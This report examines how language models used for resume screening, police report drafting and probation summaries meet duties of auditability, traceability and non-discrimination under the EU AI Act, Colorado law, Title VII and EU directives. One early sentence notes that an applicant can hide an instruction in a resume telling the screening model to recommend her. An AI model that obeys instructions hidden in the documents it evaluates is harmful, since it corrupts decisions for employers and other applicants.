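# Auditability, traceability and non-discrimination for language models in hiring and criminal justice

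## How language models are used in hiring and justice, and the three duties on them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on such models. Employers now use them to sort job applications, while police forces, probation services and courts use them to summarise files and draft documents. Most of these uses are decision support, meaning the system's output (a score, rank, summary or recommendation) informs a decision that a person or organisation makes.

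Laws and technical standards require these systems to be auditable, traceable and non-discriminatory. Auditability means that people other than the builder can check the system. Traceability means that investigators can follow a particular output back to whatever produced it. Most of the rules behind these three duties were written with an older generation of scoring tools in mind, and language models differ from those tools in ways that matter for all three.

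### Older scoring tools and language models

Older tools use a fixed formula to turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a number. The best-known example in criminal justice is COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In hiring, *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which proposes a screening system built on language models, mentions support vector machines and random forests as earlier methods. Both learn a sorting rule from past examples and apply it to new applicants. Such tools could be opaque, especially when the vendor kept the formula secret, but an examiner could at least ask for the list of inputs, and the same inputs gave the same score.

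A language model takes in free text and returns free text, so nobody has to decide beforehand which facts count. According to *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), this appeals to employers because the model can handle unstructured resumes and produce reasons that a person can read. But anything on the page may affect the result, including a name, a hobby or a turn of phrase. Instructions and evidence also both reach the model as text, so an applicant can hide an instruction to recommend her in a resume, and the model may follow it.

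A model can also give different outputs for the same input. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but small numerical differences in computation can still change the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, set the temperature to zero and still ran every resume 20 times.

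Their experiment shows how much a model's verdict depends on the prompt, the text that the software sends to the model. They took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market and generated a resume for each that met only the stated requirements. They then made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications, for 210 resumes in all, and asked four models for verdicts in six forms. For a software engineering post, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed. The same model shortlisted every version every time when asked for a yes or no. When the prompt contained two resumes to compare, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first. The resumes were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so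 the exact figures may not hold for real resumes. The effect of wording and order, which a vendor can change in minutes, is harder to dismiss.

The last difference is commercial. Companies that sold older scoring tools had usually built the formula themselves, but a company that sells a language-model product has often rented the model from someone else, who made it for general use and may replace it with a newer version.

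### Uses in hiring

For example, the recruiting software company Greenhouse names OpenAI as a supplier for 16 of the 18 AI features it lists. One feature summarizes where interviewers' scorecards agree and disagree. Another records and transcribes interviews and produces notes for each question on the scorecard. A third, Talent Matching, compares resumes with criteria that the employer has chosen and weighted, and places each applicant in a category such as Strong, Good, Partial or Limited. Greenhouse stresses that this feature rejects nobody and that recruiters make every decision. It also says that the software blocks criteria such as gender, warns when a skill could stand in for a protected trait, and records which criteria were active when an applicant received a category.

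Estimates of how common such tools are vary with who is surveyed. SHRM, the US association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, the HR figure was 60%. *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) reports from the same survey that seven of the ten most common uses were in recruiting, including resume screening and candidate matching. These figures are rough because SHRM gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another, did not weight the answers, and counted AI of every kind.

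Some estimates are higher than SHRM's, but SHRM's is safer to rely on. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covers a survey by Resume Genius, which sells resume-building tools. Nearly 80% of hiring managers in the survey reported using AI, and 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* repeats an estimate of roughly 90% of employers, but qualifies it with "allegedly". SHRM also found that 57% of HR professionals in states that regulate AI in employment did not know about the rules.

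### Uses in policing, probation and the courts

In criminal justice, language models mostly write and summarise. Draft One, from the US police equipment maker Axon, uses ChatGPT to turn an officer's body camera audio into a first draft of the police report, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, explains. Axon claims that this halves the time a report takes, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Jones (2026) found a "small but growing number" of Michigan departments using AI for the task, and a county prosecutor urging caution, in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*.

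The largest reported figures come from probation in Britain. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer* describes Justice Transcribe, a tool that transcribes and summarises supervision meetings. More than 12,000 probation officers have access to it, and it summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 2025 and mid-September 2026. Officers rely on these records to manage risk, so an omission in a summary can affect how they treat someone months later. The courts service of England and Wales is at an earlier stage, and lists case summarisation and transcription among the uses it is exploring (HMCTS, 2026).

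Jaitley and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges and received 112 replies in December 2025. Over 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. About 32% used AI to review, search, summarise or analyse documents, and 30% used it for legal research. Two judges said they used it to make decisions. The response rate was 22%, and the results could be biased in either direction because judges with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer, or more wary of admitting use. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit AI in their chambers, and almost a quarter have no official policy, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026).

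### One application, from upload to rejection

In an invented case, Amina Diallo applies in March 2026 to be an accounts assistant at a haulage company. The advertisement asks for three years of bookkeeping, experience with payroll and confident use of spreadsheets. Her resume shows all of these. It also shows a 14-month gap that ended the previous autumn, and voluntary work as treasurer of a Senegalese women's association.

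An applicant uploads her resume to a company's careers page. Software from a hiring vendor extracts the text and inserts it into a prompt, together with the job requirements, the weight the employer gave each, and an instruction to return a score from 0 to 100 and a short reason. The vendor's server then sends the prompt to a model that a third company runs.

The system has two guardrails. A guardrail is an instruction, filter, rule or permission check that constrains what goes into a model, what comes out or who may change the model. The first is a counter-bias instruction, a line in the prompt to ignore protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law forbids discrimination. The line lists sex, race, age and disability. The second is a filter that withholds any written reason in which a protected characteristic appears.

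The model returns a score of 64 and the explanation that Diallo meets the requirements but has "limited recent experience". The filter withholds nothing. Under the employer's settings, applicants who score 70 or more go to the top of the recruiter's screen and the rest go into a folder marked "not recommended". Of the 212 applicants, 38 score 70 or more. The recruiter reads those 38 resumes, glances at a few in the folder, and rejects everyone left in it with one click. Diallo receives a rejection email that gives no reason.

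A recruiter formally rejected the applicant, but the screening system's score was the reason the recruiter never opened her resume. Roy and colleagues argue more generally that a screening system influences which applications get attention even where recruiters keep formal authority.

| Part of the system | In Diallo's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A general-purpose language model | The model's developer; the vendor chooses which one to use |
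| Settings | Temperature zero, one run per resume | The vendor |
| Prompt template | Instructions to score from 0 to 100 and give a reason | The vendor |
| Job requirements and weights | Bookkeeping, payroll, spreadsheets | The employer |
| Data source | Text extracted from her PDF | Diallo supplies it; the vendor's software extracts it |
| Guardrails | Counter-bias instruction and output filter | The vendor |
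| Decision rule | 70 or more goes to the recruiter's main list | The employer |

The vendor is the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The haulage company is the deployer, which uses the system in its work. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Everything in the table together makes up the configured system, which is the thing to test and audit, more than the model alone. One good reason is that the same score can correspond to different recommendations on different models. For each of four models, Roy and colleagues found the cutoff score that best matched the model's own yes-or-no recommendations. It was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. Diallo's score of 64 would pass on the first two and fail on the others. If a vendor switched models while the employer kept its threshold at 70, the switch could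 change which applications get read, even though the haulage company had changed no settings.

Divided control also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a bad result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes AI development as a supply chain whose failures tend to appear where one company's work passes to another. Suppose the model gives too much weight to Diallo's gap. The developer didn't design its model specifically for hiring, the vendor didn't mention gaps in the prompt, and the employer never saw the prompt.

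### Three separate properties

A system is auditable if someone other than its builder can check claims about it against evidence. If a vendor advertises its product as free of bias, an outsider should be able to test that claim by running resumes through the system or examining past results.

Traceability means that an investigator can follow a particular output back to the inputs, versions, rules and people that produced it. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a bank whose chatbot has misadvised a customer. The bank would need to know which model version was live that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, development logs and email threads. In Diallo's case, an investigator would need the extracted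 text of her resume, the prompt as it stood in March, the model version, the score and reason, and the names of whoever chose 70 and whoever clicked "reject".

A system can breach the duty of non-discrimination through disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, as when Diallo's score would have been higher under another name. It can also do so through disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, marking down every career gap might have a disparate impact if women have more of them.

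A system can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose the vendor has logged everything and can produce the full history of Diallo's score of 64, including the prompt and the resume. The system could still systematically score women with gaps in their resumes lower than men with gaps, and no one could detect that pattern without comparing many applicants.

Conversely, a system may treat every group alike while its vendor deletes the logs after a week and forbids outside testing by contract. Diallo would then have been treated fairly, but neither she nor a regulator could establish that. Auditability and traceability don't guarantee each other either. A tester might run ten thousand resumes through today's system and measure the results precisely, yet be unable to explain Diallo's score because the vendor has since overwritten the prompt used in March. Another vendor might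 keep perfect logs but refuse to show them to anyone.

In practice, proving one of these properties often depends on the others. Roy and colleagues scored each resume under 80 names, some with surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Yet for one weakened resume, a model gave "Pooja Nadar", a surname from the protected group, 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Other pairs differed as sharply in the opposite direction. The researchers picked these pairs afterwards, so run-to-run variation may account for some of the gap. An audit that compared only group averages would pass this system. A real applicant named Pooja Nadar who wanted to know whether her surname had lowered her score by 23 points would need her file, the exact prompt and model version, and someone with permission to run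 them again many times under a different name.

Police reports written with AI are hard to audit when no record shows what the AI wrote. In a July 2025 investigation of Draft One, Axon's AI tool for writing police reports, EFF found that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer. EFF opposes using AI for police reports, but this finding is about what the product stores, which can be checked in documents, and EFF based it on public records and Axon's manuals. EFF points out that if a report contains biased wording, no record shows whether the officer or the software introduced it. A defence lawyer then has no record to use when questioning the officer about the wording, and a researcher who suspects that the software describes some groups of suspects differently can't separate its sentences from the officer's.

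## Which systems count as high-risk, and who must do what by when

In the EU, a company's duty to document, test and log an AI system depends mainly on whether the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. High-risk systems are lawful but carry the strictest duties short of a ban. The Act applies to any vendor that sells in the EU, and to vendors elsewhere if customers use the system's output in the EU.

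A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety certification, such as a lift or a medical device. Tools for hiring and criminal justice count as high-risk under Annex III, which lists purposes the legislators considered risky.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed reading of the rules. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It aimed to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. The guidelines won't be binding even after adoption, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best available guide to how regulators will treat a particular tool.

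### The test, step by step

Whether a system is high-risk depends first on its intended purpose. Annex III names eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and lists specific uses within each. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, such as targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The list of uses is exhaustive. A tool that monitors what people write online about an employer falls outside it because the tool is not used to select people.

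A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation, taken together. A vendor that advertises a tool for finding the best applicants therefore can't avoid high-risk status by calling it a filing aid in the contract. Saying that a recruiter makes every decision, as Greenhouse does for its matching feature, doesn't help much either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that human oversight can't exempt a system from the high-risk duties because it is one of those duties.

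A system with a listed purpose can still escape under Article 6(3), which exempts it if it does any one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

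The four conditions share the idea that the system doesn't materially influence the outcome. The Commission wants regulators to read them narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Converting files to text or spotting duplicates is procedural, but scoring a file is not, nor is labelling it "useful" or "less useful", because such a label involves a judgement that carries over into the decision. Preparation can include pointing an official to the relevant law, but not evaluating the case.

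A small change in function can make an exempt tool high-risk. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter is exempt. It is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself or also compares resumes with the description.

A system that profiles people is never exempt. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under that definition, profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. The rule covers recruiters as well as applicants. Software that searches anonymised past decisions for signs of bias is exempt, but software that evaluates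 the individual recruiters who made those decisions is profiling them, so it remains high-risk.

The provider applies this test to its own product. If it concludes that the product is exempt, it must document its reasons before selling the product and register it in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to shorten the registration form. The public will still see which condition a provider relies on, but providers no longer have to summarize their grounds on the form. The legislators argue that exempt systems pose little risk and deserve less paperwork. That argument assumes the provider classified its product correctly, which the summary would have let outsiders check. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can still demand the full assessment, reclassify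 the product and impose penalties.

### A resume ranker, a resume summariser and a scheduling chatbot

The resume ranker is the easiest case to classify. The European Commission's draft lists a tool as high-risk if it compares resumes with a job description and produces scores, rankings or categories such as "high fit" and "low fit", even if recruiters are free to override it. The system that gave Amina Diallo 64 out of 100 fits this description, and Greenhouse's Talent Matching is similar. No exemption is available, because scoring someone's suitability for a job evaluates a personal aspect and is therefore profiling. The draft also lists as high-risk a background-checking tool that flags unexplained employment gaps, among other things.

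The summariser is harder to classify, and the draft has no example that matches it exactly. The draft exempts software that organises resume information into a searchable database, classifies degrees into standard categories, or displays an unaltered employment history. It does not exempt software that assesses how well a candidate's experience fits the job, or produces a skills profile that affects who makes the shortlist.

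A tool that copies employers, dates and degrees into the same fields for every applicant is therefore probably exempt, but one that writes "limited recent experience" probably isn't, because "limited" is a judgement against some standard. Most summaries by language models fall between the two. Even a summary without adjectives leaves things out, and if recruiters read only the summary, an omission can decide whether an applicant is rejected. In its discussion of visa files, the Commission allows the procedural exemption only where the software doesn't filter out or hide documents. Similar reasoning would count against a summariser that drops Diallo's work as a treasurer. A careful vendor would treat any free-text summariser as high-risk unless it could show that recruiters also read the resumes. The draft is inconsistent about which exemption applies, since it describes the resume database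 as a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph of the Act on preparatory tasks.

The European Commission's *Employment* page, which sets out the draft's hiring examples, lists interview scheduling among the exempt cases. Its example is a tool that matches calendars, sends reminders and arranges accommodations such as sign language interpretation. A chatbot that does only this performs a narrow procedural task. If it also asks applicants whether they have a driving licence and offers no interview to those who say no, it filters applications and the exemption no longer applies. In either case, the provider must make sure applicants know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

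The Commission treats components that together influence a decision as one system, including AI agents that pass work to each other, so vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. If a summariser's output feeds the ranker, the whole system is high-risk.

### The model's maker, the provider and the deployer

Three companies helped produce Diallo's score, and the Act gives each different duties. The maker of the general-purpose model must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties concern the model in general, and the maker doesn't have to test it for hiring.

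The vendor, as the provider, carries most of the burden, even though it only rents the model.

| Provider's duty | Articles | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find, test for and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life |
| Data governance | 10 | Check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination |
| Technical documentation | 11, 18 | Write it before sale, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years |
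| Logging | 12, 19 | Build in automatic logs and keep those under the provider's control |
| Instructions for use | 13 | Explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks to deployers |
| Human oversight | 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| Accuracy and security | 15 | Reach and maintain suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
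| Quality management | 17 | Run written procedures covering all of the above |
| Conformity and registration | 43, 47–49 | Assess compliance, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register the system |
| After sale | 20, 72, 73 | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents |

Some of these duties are hard to meet with somebody else's model. The vendor can't inspect the model's training data, for instance, and may not know when the model's behaviour has changed. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier sets out the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council added this duty to those whose breach can lead to a fine, which gives a small vendor some leverage over a large AI company.

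The haulage company is the deployer. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it holds and tell applicants it is using the system. If the vendor's instructions warn against rejecting people on the score alone, the recruiter who clicked "reject" for a whole folder of unread resumes has put her employer in breach.

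Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is most likely to surprise employers, because general-purpose chatbots are so easy to repurpose. If the haulage company cancels its contract with the vendor, buys a general-purpose assistant and writes a standard prompt to rank every applicant, it has built a resume ranker and may have to do everything in the table.

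When an employer uses a general-purpose assistant for hiring, who counts as the provider of a high-risk system depends partly on how the assistant's maker has described the product. In the European Commission's view, a maker that presents a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, has given it a high-risk purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. This reading could make the maker of a general-purpose assistant the provider of a high-risk hiring system it never designed. It would also push makers to exclude high-risk uses clearly, in which case an employer that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider.

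As amended, Article 25 requires the original provider to give a new provider, such as this employer, technical documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information needed to meet them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, in which it will have to specify how much prompting or configuring changes a system's purpose.

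### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights

Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

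For the uses discussed here, the duty falls on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services. It also applies to banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so the haulage company would not have to do the assessment, but a public hospital hiring an accounts assistant with the same vendor's ranker would, even though the applicants face the same risk. The haulage company may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, and the 2026 amendment lets deployers who must do both assessments reuse parts of one in the other.

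### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendment published in the Official Journal nine days before that date postponed them. The European Parliament and Council said this was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most outright bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work |
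| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems with a purpose listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

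The December 2027 deadline in this table does not apply to every resume ranker. Under the amended Article 111, a system already on the market before the high-risk duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model of system, so a vendor that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards. Diallo's ranker was in use in March 2026, so in principle it could run for years without meeting any duty in the provider's table. The Commission's draft guidelines still give August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the Official Journal text ties it to the new start dates.

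The definition of a significant change in design matters a lot for language models because vendors often rewrite prompts and replace models. Replacing a model looks significant in practice, since a score of 64 can pass on one model and fail on another. But the amendment doesn't settle whether a replacement counts, and vendors have an incentive to call it routine maintenance.

The amendment also made it easier to test for bias, and that part already applies. Testing can require data on ethnicity, health or religion, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access, may not pass the data on,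 and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The extension doesn't require testing, so an employer can choose not to use it to check how its ranker treats ethnic minorities.

### What standards can prove

The Act requires a provider to manage risks and examine data for bias, but it doesn't specify how many resumes to test or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission then publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the Official Journal. From that point, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

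This presumption of conformity helps vendors because it gives them a list of things to do instead of an open-ended argument about what the law requires. It covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and an authority can rebut it with evidence that a system doesn't comply. Vendors don't have to follow a standard, but those that take another route must show with their own evidence that it is good enough.

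CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, have been drafting standards on quality management, risk management, bias and logging. The quality management draft, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still described the standards as delayed. A vendor would be sensible to build to the drafts to avoid a rush in 2027, but even a near-final draft gives no presumption of conformity.

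In the meantime, many vendors point to two other documents. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of a system's effects on people, internal audits and continual improvement, and an outside body can certify that an organisation has these in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificates for it. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A companion document from 2024 applies the framework to generative AI.

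Both are useful to a company that has never listed its AI systems or decided who answers for them. The framework helps more with measurement, while certification to the ISO standard gives customers a third-party check. But neither is a harmonised standard under the Act, so neither gives a presumption of conformity. More fundamentally, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work, whereas the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. Diallo's vendor could hold a valid certificate, with a risk register and quarterly reviews, while its ranker marked down women with career gaps. An employer shown such a certificate should still ask for test results on the configured system it is about to buy.

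### Colorado's lighter model

Colorado's original Act, SB 24-205 of 2024, was closer to the EU's approach. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. A company that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected its own violations could have used this as a defence.

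The Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of care and requires notice, records and human review, starting on 1 January 2027.

The best argument for the lighter law is that an employer can tell whether it has complied, because it knows whether it gave notice. A duty of reasonable care is much vaguer when experts disagree about how to measure fairness, and a small company might respond by buying an expensive report or by giving up a tool that was better than its recruiters. The EU's experience gives this argument some support, as it had to postpone its own detailed duties because the standards and supervisors weren't ready. Colorado's rules will apply eleven months before the EU's high-risk duties do. Records and human review also help an individual applicant with a complaint, which a risk assessment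 in a vendor's files may never do.

The case against relying on notice, records and human review is that they mostly work one applicant at a time, while discrimination by software is often visible only across many applicants. If Diallo applied in Denver in 2027, she might learn that software had assessed her and get a person to look at her resume again, but neither would show her that the ranker scored women with resume gaps below men with resume gaps. The reviewer might also defer to the score, or agree with it for the same bad reason. Under the 2024 Act, somebody would have had to look for this difference in scores in advance, because a company that never checked for a foreseeable risk could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care.

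This second argument is stronger for high-volume hiring, where one faulty prompt can affect thousands of people before anyone complains. It is weaker if Colorado's records are complete enough for a regulator or court to reconstruct the comparison afterwards. The lighter law therefore relies heavily on existing discrimination law, which applies to an employer's decisions whether or not software helped make them.

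## The legal duty not to discriminate

Discrimination law covered hiring long before software scored resumes, and it applies to the decision that rejected Amina Diallo whatever the AI rules require. In the US, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability. The EU has three main directives. One from 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin, another from the same year covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and a third from 2006 covers sex.

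American and European law both forbid disparate treatment and disparate impact, which European lawyers call direct and indirect discrimination, but they differ in who has to prove what. This difference matters a great deal when a language model scores applicants, because the employer and its vendor hold nearly all the evidence.

### Disparate treatment under Title VII

Employers rarely admit to discriminating, so US courts let a claimant build her case in steps set out by the Supreme Court in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). She first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer turned her down and kept looking or chose someone else. The employer must then give a legitimate reason, but need not prove that it was its real reason. The claimant must then persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination. Since 1991 she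 can also win by proving that a protected characteristic was one of several motives.

Diallo would get past the first step easily, because the model's explanation was that she met the requirements. The company would answer that she had limited recent experience. A name-swap test, which runs the same file repeatedly with only the name changed, could undermine that answer. If her resume regularly scores 75 under an English name, her limited recent experience can't explain her score of 64.

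It would be harder to show that anyone had a discriminatory motive. The recruiter never opened Diallo's resume and may not have known that she was a woman or had ties to Senegal. The vendor had instructed the model to ignore race and sex. Her lawyers could argue that a process that uses national origin is discriminatory whatever anyone intended. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that a battery maker's good intentions didn't excuse a policy of barring fertile women from certain jobs. But that company had chosen its policy and written it down, whereas nobody chose the model's sensitivity to a name, and perhaps nobody knew about it. Diallo might therefore have to rely on disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent.

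### Disparate impact under Title VII

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements worked as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups.

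Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
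3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In Diallo's case, the practice would be the ranker's score combined with the cutoff of 70. To show an impact on women, she would need the scores and sex of all 212 applicants, which she could probably get only through a court order. She might not have to prove which words in a resume lowered the score. Title VII lets a court treat a process as a single practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis, and a language model fits that description well.

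At the second step, the company would have to defend a criterion it never chose. Its advertisement asked for three years of bookkeeping, and the model added the preference for recent experience. The company could argue that bookkeeping skills decline without recent practice, but it would need evidence that they do so in this job and that applicants who score below 70 tend to do the job worse.

The third step may help claimants more with language models than it did with written exams, because a new prompt takes minutes to write and a new exam takes months to design. Diallo's expert could tell the model to count total experience and disregard gaps, rerun all 212 resumes and compare the shortlists. If the second list had equally qualified people and more women, the company would struggle to explain why it kept using the first prompt. But the expert would need access to the system, and would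 have little evidence of how well either list predicts good work, since the company was filling only one post.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

Suppose instead that the haulage company is in Lyon. Under the directives, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent. An employer can justify direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as a genuine occupational requirement, although the rules on age allow more exceptions. If Diallo's gap was maternity leave and the company marked her down for it, that is sex discrimination under the 2006 directive.

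Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The word "would" means that a claimant doesn't always need statistics. The employer can justify the practice if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve that aim. A practice isn't necessary if something less harmful would achieve the same aim, so the test has no separate step for alternatives.

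The directives also shift the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. This applies to direct as well as indirect discrimination, whereas under Title VII the claimant in a disparate treatment case generally bears the burden of persuasion throughout.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest how this could work with an opaque ranker. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid supplements under criteria that its workers couldn't see, and women earned less on average. The Court held that the employer had to prove its system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a Russian-born software developer without an interview and told her nothing about the person it hired. The Court held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court deciding whether to presume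 discrimination could consider a refusal to disclose anything. Diallo's rejection email gave no reason either, and if the company and vendor also refused to explain the score, a court could count that refusal against the company.

| | Title VII | EU directives |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of motive | Needed for disparate treatment | Not needed |
| Final burden on unequal treatment | Claimant | Employer, once the facts suggest discrimination |
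| Justifying a neutral practice | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Claimant shows that one exists and the employer refuses it | Employer shows that nothing less harmful would do |

### The Justice Department's case against the guidelines

The US federal government has turned against disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to stop enforcing it as far as possible. The Justice Department quotes the order as objecting that any difference in outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional.

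The EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure that has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it with evidence linking it to job performance. The Guidelines also include the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap in selection rates is large enough to suggest adverse impact.

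The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to decide by race. It reasons that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, and that validating a requirement as job-related is costly. By the Office's count, one type of validation study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. An employer that wants to avoid both the study and a lawsuit therefore has a reason to adjust its results until they are equal across groups. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, white candidates did better, and the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost their chance of promotion, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would be liable. The Office concludes that the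 government may not pressure employers to discriminate by race, since it may not do so itself.

The Office reads Title VII's disparate-impact provisions as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination and narrows each step of the analysis accordingly, but it doesn't conclude that the provisions are void. An employer would need only a rational business purpose, and requirements such as aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless shown to be arbitrary. The claimant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works as well and costs no more. She would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable.

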